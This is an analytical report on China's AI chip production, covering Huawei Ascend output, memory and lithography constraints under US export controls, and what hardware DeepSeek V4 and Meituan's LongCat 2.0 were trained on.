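SMIC makes "7-nanometre-class" chips with DUV machines. The name is a marketing label, and the finest wires on such a chip are actually about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of about the same width. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

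narrowest line = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k* depends on how engineers shape the light and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, while standard EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33:

DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

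EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nanometres

A DUV machine cannot print 20-nanometre lines in one exposure. SMIC gets around this with multipatterning, which builds up a dense pattern in several stages. For example, the machine might print every second line, then the lines in between. The finest layers need more exposures, or extra rounds of depositing and etching material.

A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one, so the factory produces fewer wafers. Each extra step can also introduce a defect or a slight misalignment. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the chips, the factory would lose 26 percent of its output.

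Defects do the most damage to large chips. If they fall randomly across a wafer, the yield, or the share of dies that work, is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls as dies get larger, using a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, which would have a yield of about 18 percent. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which would have a yield of about 35 percent.

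Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to improve yield, but they also made the new chip slower. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, while Epoch AI's figures imply that the older 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030.

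### Processors from Taiwan

Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC, so at first it did not have to depend on SMIC's yields. American rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Epoch AI writes that Huawei evaded these rules in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei.

Analysts were slow to recognise how many dies TSMC had supplied. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis called the supply a huge failure of enforcement but thought it was small compared with SMIC's production. Eleven months later, Patel and others at the firm put the total at more than 2.9 million dies and concluded that these had kept Huawei's production going through 2024 and 2025.

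Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two:

2025: 653,000 × 2 + 152,000 ≈ 1.46 million dies

2024: between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies

Both years: about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei loses a fifth of its chips in packaging, which would raise the number it needed to between 2.5 and 2.8 million. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend Huawei shipped in those two years. SMIC did make some of the dies, but Huawei's shipments are very weak evidence of how many it could produce. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire had suspected in December 2025 that TSMC might have made nearly all of Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, because the next model was going to be weaker.

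BIS responded in January 2025 by shifting the burden of proof onto foundries, companies such as TSMC that make chips to other firms' designs. A foundry must now presume that any processor it makes with 16-nanometre or finer technology is a controlled AI chip. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on an approved list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, also a 7-nanometre chip, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density a single Ascend die would have about 43 billion, so a front company could not truthfully claim it was under the limit.

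This made the earlier scheme harder to repeat but may not have cut Huawei off entirely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues still believed that TSMC was making network switches and data-centre processors for Huawei through shell companies. Having these non-AI chips made in Taiwan leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of Congress has since urged the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers vet their customers, apparently the same one.

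### Memory from South Korea

Huawei acquired most of its stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally. BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and press reports had predicted them for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China between the announcement and the deadline. That was more than half of the 13 million stacks China had obtained from all suppliers. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

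Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which distributors attached HBM to non-functional chips and shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove the memory. They believe this route closed after they exposed it. Epoch AI still assumes some smuggling in 2026, based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, but calls this part of its estimate highly speculative.

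### What Huawei will make in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 model works out Huawei's output from the memory it can get. Its central estimate is as follows:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

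These 1.5 million chips provide about 880,000 H100e of computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips providing 23 million H100e, about 26 times as much. Even at the ends of the uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, its total would be only 6 percent of Nvidia's. The comparison uses specified speeds, which probably overstates Huawei's relative computing power, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps its chips busier.

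The 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled memory account for about 43 percent of Huawei's 880,000 H100e, so a large part of this year's output still depends on foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 120,000 H100e, or half a percent of Nvidia's output.

The 950PR shows how Huawei is adapting to its shortage of HBM. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which an AI service reads the user's whole prompt before it starts writing an answer. Prefill involves a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory, so a chip with slow memory can do it fairly well. The 950PR's memory has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and is probably a variant of the kind used in phones. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and is better suited to writing answers.

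Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large services. They forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's later figure. Their forecast of total production was too low mainly because Huawei found a use for chips without HBM on a scale they had not expected.

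Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, compared with 72 chips in one of Nvidia's standard racks, and it plans to ship a system with 8,192 in late 2026. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot offer that across 8,192 chips, so messages between distant chips must share narrower links. The larger system should work well when software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how often that happens.

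### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI models what Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. It relies on forecasts from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei would get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese designers competed for it. A smaller company, XMC, would make a tenth as much as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. The model also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.

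On those assumptions, Huawei would produce about a million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI explains the gap with a simple product:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

China would therefore catch up quickly in memory, but Nvidia's chips would do much more calculation per gigabyte. By 2028, SMIC's manufacturing process would limit Huawei about as much as the supply of memory would. Huawei's output would reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth instead of calculating speed. Bandwidth is a fairer measure for some of the work of answering users.

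The 2028 projection is barely higher than the estimate for 2026 because it leaves out chips made with smuggled HBM or slower memory, which account for most of this year's production. Huawei's published plans do not include more chips with slower memory, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce. A million H100e is therefore closer to a lower bound, provided that SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

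The projection for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes China will be starting 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and using 30 percent of them for HBM. Another published estimate is only 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI also has to guess the specifications of a chip Huawei has not yet described. The result is 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030, so the gap should be wider.

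Over the next decade, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processing circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not expect to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. A stack works only if both of its dies work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half the stacks of two phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of the stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies would. The United States has not yet put export controls on many of the machines that bond the layers together, which gives Huawei a way around the EUV ban.

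### More optimistic forecasts

Analysts who expect more from China mostly point to the number of processors it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, which they considered conservative. They argued that SMIC would need at most 20,000 a month to supply Huawei in large volume. At the 18 percent yield in the earlier example, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 3.4 million working 665-square-millimetre dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs. Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would provide only about 1.6 million dies of that size a month, fewer than the millions a month that Patel and colleagues describe.

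If there had been enough HBM, they calculated, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100e, over four times Epoch AI's estimate of actual production. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the HBM controls, because Huawei would have had to outbid American companies for scarce HBM. But it shows why Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask it to relax those on lithography machines.

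China could also make HBM faster than Epoch AI assumes. HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked and wired together, and CXMT already makes those dies in large numbers. It was processing about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and the forecasts in Epoch AI's model put HBM at less than 9 percent of its capacity in 2026 and 20 percent in 2028. If CXMT could equip its existing lines for stacking, it could therefore make much more HBM without building new factories. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy some of the most important ones from Japan. They complained that BIS had not put the company on the Entity List.

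Past forecasts underestimated how many chips Huawei would make but not its share of the world's computing power. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire treated 800,000 Ascends as an aggressive assumption for 2025, twice the highest public estimate he accepted, but Epoch AI now considers that number the most likely. McGuire calculated that if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates a similar percentage for 1.5 million chips.

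### The Horinger data centre

Some of the Ascends are in a large data centre that Huawei has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images, company statements and local government announcements. In one image, for instance, blurred colours on the cooling fans show that the fans were turning. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. Another building should bring it to about 104,000 in December.

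Horinger will then have about as much computing speed as the largest American clusters had in early 2025, but it uses more electricity. Its chips and other computing equipment draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while the large H100 cluster that Sastry and colleagues described drew about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so this probably matters less there than in the United States.

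The project's only new building under construction in August 2026 will reportedly hold up to 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, which would raise the project's total to about 141,000 H100e.

### Whether the controls speeded up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers and money it needed. While Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips, which they preferred, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. Now that many of them have to use Ascends, their engineers find faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the next generation more attractive. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up in software, though it thinks the process has barely begun.

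State money has followed, with the third round of China's national chip fund, which started in May 2024, investing $2 billion in CXMT. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei set up to copy foreign equipment, has raised $2.8 billion. Faisal reports that Huawei's AI chip shipments will have roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, while Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that further American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a strong interest in making that argument, because it expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China.

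Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency well before 2022. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese toolmakers will take over the easier parts of the market whatever the West does, because the government subsidises them and pushes factories to buy from them. Selling foreign machines to China can even help local competitors. Chinese factories often install a domestic tool beside the imported one and run the same experiments on both, which gives the domestic toolmaker results it can use to improve its machine.

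A rising market share is also weak evidence of a stronger industry. Suppose a country buys 2 million foreign chips and makes 500,000 of its own. If a ban stops the imports and local production doubles, the domestic share rises from 20 to 100 percent, but the country gets 1 million chips instead of 2.5 million.

The two kinds of control probably have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. A ban on buying Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while a ban on machines and memory limits how many Huawei can make and how good they are. So far the limits on supply seem to matter more. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre-class chips in 2023 and still relies on that class of process, even though it has had money and eager customers. Huawei might have sold fewer Ascends without the chip ban, but it could have made far better ones if it had EUV machines and unrestricted HBM.

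Better evidence would come from comparing tools that are equally hard to make but face different controls. If the controls speed up Chinese development, local toolmakers should have advanced faster after 2022 in the restricted categories than in the unrestricted ones. Similar progress in both would suggest that Beijing's own plans are the main cause. However, 2022 is an imperfect dividing line because Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and 2020.

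The machines that bond stacked chips are an early, ambiguous test of whether China would replace foreign tools even without export controls. These machines are largely uncontrolled, and China has been buying more of them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. That suggests Chinese companies keep buying foreign tools when they can. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a competing machine in March 2026, although no ban had cut off the foreign ones. If factories switch to Naura's machine while they can still buy Besi's, that would support the view that Beijing wants to replace foreign tools with or without controls.

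Lithography will be the most important test. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to be ready until after 2030. If SMIC used them to make large numbers of advanced chips before then, the critics' case would be much stronger, especially if records showed that the work began or grew sharply because of the controls. Taking apart new Ascend chips would also help show how much of each chip China makes.

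### The MATCH Act

Congress is trying to close the gaps between American and allied rules with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Members introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. It would write the main equipment controls into law, so a president could not lift them alone. The version introduced in April would also ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. China can still buy some older DUV machines, including one ASML model that Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of making 7-nanometre-class chips.

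Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

The dispute is mostly about servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, and they keep staff on site to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. For example, DUV machines periodically need new lasers, and it is unclear whether the suppliers could still send them or whether the Chinese company RSLaser could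 provide substitutes. ChinaTalk thinks China could eventually replace foreign etching and deposition tools, but that losing ASML's machines might cripple its advanced chipmaking for years.

The bill has since become weaker on this point. Faisal writes that the negotiated version would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of banning the work outright. The effect would depend on how the administration handled the applications, and Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the bill.

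The Dutch government objects to American law applying to Dutch companies. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the MATCH Act went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would ask the US government not to enforce it if it passed. Like the Chip Security Act, it is due to become part of the annual defence bill, which was still pending on 5 December.

If it does pass, Chinese companies will probably use the 150 days to stock up on machines and spare parts. Samsung rushed to ship HBM to China in a window of about four weeks.

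## DeepSeek V4 and LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips

Huawei's chip output is a few percent of Nvidia's, but training one model takes only a small part of Huawei's output. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Meituan and DeepSeek, each released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but reports conflict about which chips it used for training.

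### Why pre-training is the hardest part

Before a model is ready for inference, it learns from trillions of tokens in pre-training. Developers then refine it in post-training with selected examples or trial and error, as DeepSeek did for R1.

Inference is the easiest of these to move to weaker chips. Each group of chips that holds a copy of the model works independently, so an operator can make up for slow chips by adding groups, and a breakdown affects only one group. Inference also depends heavily on memory speed, where Chinese chips lag least. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) points out that much of post-training is similar, because trial-and-error learning spends most of its time generating answers.

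In pre-training, all the chips have to exchange results at every step, so they all wait for the slowest one. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them, which means more data traffic between chips and more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 5,000 chips would have a failure about every nine hours, and a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every 53 minutes. Each failure can force the whole cluster to go back to its last saved copy of the model.

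### LongCat 2.0

Meituan released LongCat 2.0 for free commercial use on 6 July 2026. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) called it the first model of its size trained entirely on domestic chips. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters for each token, or about 48 billion on average. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 accelerators. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

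6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about three times as much as V3 took. Meituan has not published how long the run lasted, but Cunningham estimates 33 days on the assumption that the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. On Epoch AI's figures for the two-die 910C, a single-die 910B would have a peak speed of about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Cunningham assumes that the chips achieved 30 percent of their peak, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that the cluster made progress for only 40 to 75 percent of the time because of failures, restarts and delays. The middle of that range gives:

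Speed per chip: 400 trillion × 0.30 × 0.575 ≈ 69 trillion operations per second

Work: 1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (69 trillion × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

Duration: 1.7 million ÷ 50,000 ≈ 34 days

The ends of the range give 26 and 48 days. Meituan's figures are too vague to narrow the estimate. An early version of its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, mentioned "millions of accelerator-hours", while 1.7 million chip-days is about 40 million chip-hours.

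Which chip Meituan used is also uncertain. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that they were not 910Cs, which have 128 gigabytes each. But a 910C's memory is divided between its two dies, and engineers often treat each die as a separate processor with 64 gigabytes. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that others have inferred from similar clues that Meituan used 910Cs, though neither Meituan nor Huawei has confirmed it. If Meituan had 50,000 complete 910Cs, the training run could have taken about 17 days.

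Either chip would make it harder to call the hardware domestic, because many Ascends contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Meituan's cluster may therefore show what China can do with a stock of foreign parts it can no longer easily replace.

### Designing a model around weak chips

Meituan said memory was its main bottleneck. In the common training method AdamW, the chips store three 4-byte numbers for every parameter: a precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide its corrections. For a model the size of LongCat, these take up:

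1.6 trillion × 12 bytes ≈ 19 terabytes

That would fill the memory of 300 chips with 64 gigabytes each, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. With less memory per chip, engineers have to split the model into more pieces, which have to exchange more data.

Meituan divided the work in six ways, including by expert, by data and by stage of processing. It grouped up to 48 machines into "superpods" with fast internal links, and says this layout increased training speed by roughly 30 percent. The model also uses sparse attention, examining only part of the preceding text for each new token, which reduces computation and memory traffic.

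Another feature of LongCat reduces computation but uses more memory. The model can look up recurring token patterns in a 135-billion-parameter table instead of computing them. At two bytes per parameter, the table takes up 270 gigabytes, more than four 64-gigabyte chips can hold, so Meituan had to devise a separate method of spreading it across the cluster.

Meituan says it completed the run without ever having to return to an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong. If so, its engineers kept a very large cluster stable, but outsiders cannot check this. Meituan has not disclosed how much of the chips' speed it used, how often they failed or how much time it lost to recovery. These figures would show how much computing power and time it lost by using Chinese chips. Meituan was more open about its previous model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gave a training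 time of 30 days and said the system had been available 98.48 percent of the time.

### What DeepSeek used for V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. These figures imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ training operations for Pro, almost the same as for LongCat, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash.

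Fortune (2026) wrote on the day of the release that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters' Baptista reported the same day that DeepSeek had not said which chips it used, and that Huawei had said its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. The Reuters report is more specific about who said what, and it gives Huawei's chips a much smaller role. Huawei did not specify which part of the training they did, so it could have been post-training.

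Two months earlier, an unnamed senior Trump administration official had said that DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

DeepSeek's technical report contains some indirect evidence about which chips the company used for training. DeepSeek tested a method of speeding up the model's experts on both Nvidia chips and Ascends, but published only the Nvidia version. The report's description of the attention mechanism's backward pass, which only training requires, also mentions "SMs", Nvidia's term for the processing units on its chips. DeepSeek therefore probably wrote its main training code for Nvidia, though it could have had another version for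 Ascends. Liu and Osawa, in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, cited three people who said the company was using Huawei's chips for smaller models and keeping Nvidia's for the largest. Huawei's claim about Flash is consistent with that account.

More evidence came from a leaked record of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and investors in July 2026. Liang reportedly said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he also said larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused a funding round after the leak, which suggests the record is at least partly genuine. But even if that remark was recorded accurately, it does not show which chips DeepSeek used for V4.

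There is much stronger evidence that DeepSeek runs V4 on Ascends than that it pre-trained V4-Pro on them. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code with which it serves V4.1 Flash on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In November, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on the chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes this as extending the partnership from inference to full training, which suggests that DeepSeek had not already pre-trained V4 on Ascends.

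### The work of moving to Ascends

DeepSeek seems to have tried to train on Ascends before. According to Tom's Hardware, reports in August 2025 claimed that Huawei's servers could not handle training a planned model called R2, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia despite government pressure to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek then spent months working with Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to get V4 running on their chips, according to a report relayed by The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* says this work delayed V4 by months, but the article is weak evidence because it gets the model's size wrong.

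*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) details how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute worked with Huawei to post-train V4-Pro, adjusting all its parameters. They used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. With the existing Ascend software, the chips reached only 11.67 percent of their peak speed.

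The engineers found several causes. Communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. Because memory was limited, the team had to split large multiplications among four processors, a technique called tensor parallelism that DeepSeek had avoided when it trained V3. The slowest operation was the backward pass of V4's sparse attention, in which the arithmetic circuits were active less than 10 percent of the time because the chip was fetching scattered data. The chips also ran more than 200,000 small programs in each training step, and starting each one took time.

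To fix this, the team split the multiplications between two processors instead of four and merged many of the small programs. They moved some of the training data described above, such as AdamW's running averages, into the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it back while the chips were calculating. They also built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest code. Utilisation rose to 34.22 percent, close to the 39 percent DeepSeek achieved with V3 on H800s.

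Better software had nearly tripled the speed of the same chips, so much of the initial shortfall came from software and could be fixed. But this was post-training on a cluster perhaps a fiftieth the size of Meituan's, and failures and delays would be less of a problem at that scale.

Slow links do not seem to be the main obstacle to running large mixtures of experts on Ascends. DeepSeek calculates that a chip can hide V4-Pro's expert traffic behind its calculations if it performs no more than 6,144 operations in the time its links take to carry one byte. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the Ascend 950 at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, with links that carry 2 terabytes per second:

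10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 500 operations per byte

This is well within the limit, at least between chips in the same superpod. The Shenzhen team similarly found that expert traffic made up only 14.5 percent of communication time on the 910C. Most of the rest came from combining results and passing data between stages of the model.

### How many Ascends equal one Nvidia chip

Liang reportedly described DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends as equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, or four to one. Cunningham compared the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's new chip for training and for writing answers, with Nvidia's GB300 and found that the ratio depends on the work:

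| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Peak calculating speed | About 5 |
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

The inference and training ratios come from a model of expected performance, not from running the same job on both systems. The inference ratio falls between the memory and calculation ratios, as expected, because inference depends on both. The training ratio is higher than the gap in peak speed because Cunningham expects large Ascend clusters to lose more time to communication and failures. Better software could reduce those losses, as it did in Shenzhen, but the fivefold gap in peak speed would remain.

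At these rates, Ascends are already useful for serving DeepSeek's customers. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of them could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4-Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if all went to V4-Pro. He estimates demand from DeepSeek's business customers and developers at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek said in April that Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei had delivered large numbers of 950s.

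According to Cunningham, the 950DT also uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. The main disadvantage of using the new chips for inference is therefore having to buy, house and connect more of them.

### A training run the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a larger test. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not said how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The simple rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. The true figure could be well above or below either estimate if Moonshot used a different amount of data.

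Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take 49 days to do this much pre-training, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. The central Ascend estimate is 2.45 million chip-days, so a laboratory could finish in 90 days with about 27,000 Ascends or in 30 days with about 81,000. The Ascend estimate assumes that each chip delivers around 11 percent of its 8-bit peak, compared with about 17 percent for the H800s DeepSeek used to train V3.

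The final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory needs, because researchers also have to test designs, train smaller models and do post-training. At five times 2.45 million chip-days, the whole programme would occupy 50,000 Ascends for about eight months. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. Huawei will probably make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such programme would use a sixth to a third of them, and those chips would not be available to serve users. DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 is far too small for such a programme.

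China can therefore probably train a model like K3 without Nvidia, but it would need eight to ten times as many chips to finish in the same time, and months of engineering to adapt the model and its software. Cunningham concludes that export controls may increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models and clusters more than whether they can build them. That is reasonable for models of this size, but the extra chips or time needed grow with the size of the run. At these per-chip speeds, 50,000 Ascends would take about 200 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, while 50,000 GB300s would take about three weeks.

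## Chips rented abroad and models trained on American outputs

A Chinese developer can benefit from American chips that never enter China. It can rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over a network (remote access), or train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). American rules left remote access largely legal until November 2026. American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but have trouble preventing it.

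### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to things that cross a border. When an engineer in Hangzhou rents a server in Malaysia, data crosses the border but the chips stay in Malaysia. Long before large language models, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

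The rules were stricter about owning chips than renting them. BIS's January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), kept the presumption that officials would refuse to let Chinese companies buy advanced chips, even for use outside China. A Chinese company therefore could not buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or American company that had bought them. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called renting "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules.

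The Biden administration tried to close this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. TechSpot reports that the rule would have treated leasing restricted chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for 18 months.

### Who rented, and how much

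China's largest internet companies were among the main customers. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance moved model training to Southeast Asia, where they used chips such as the H100 and A100. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

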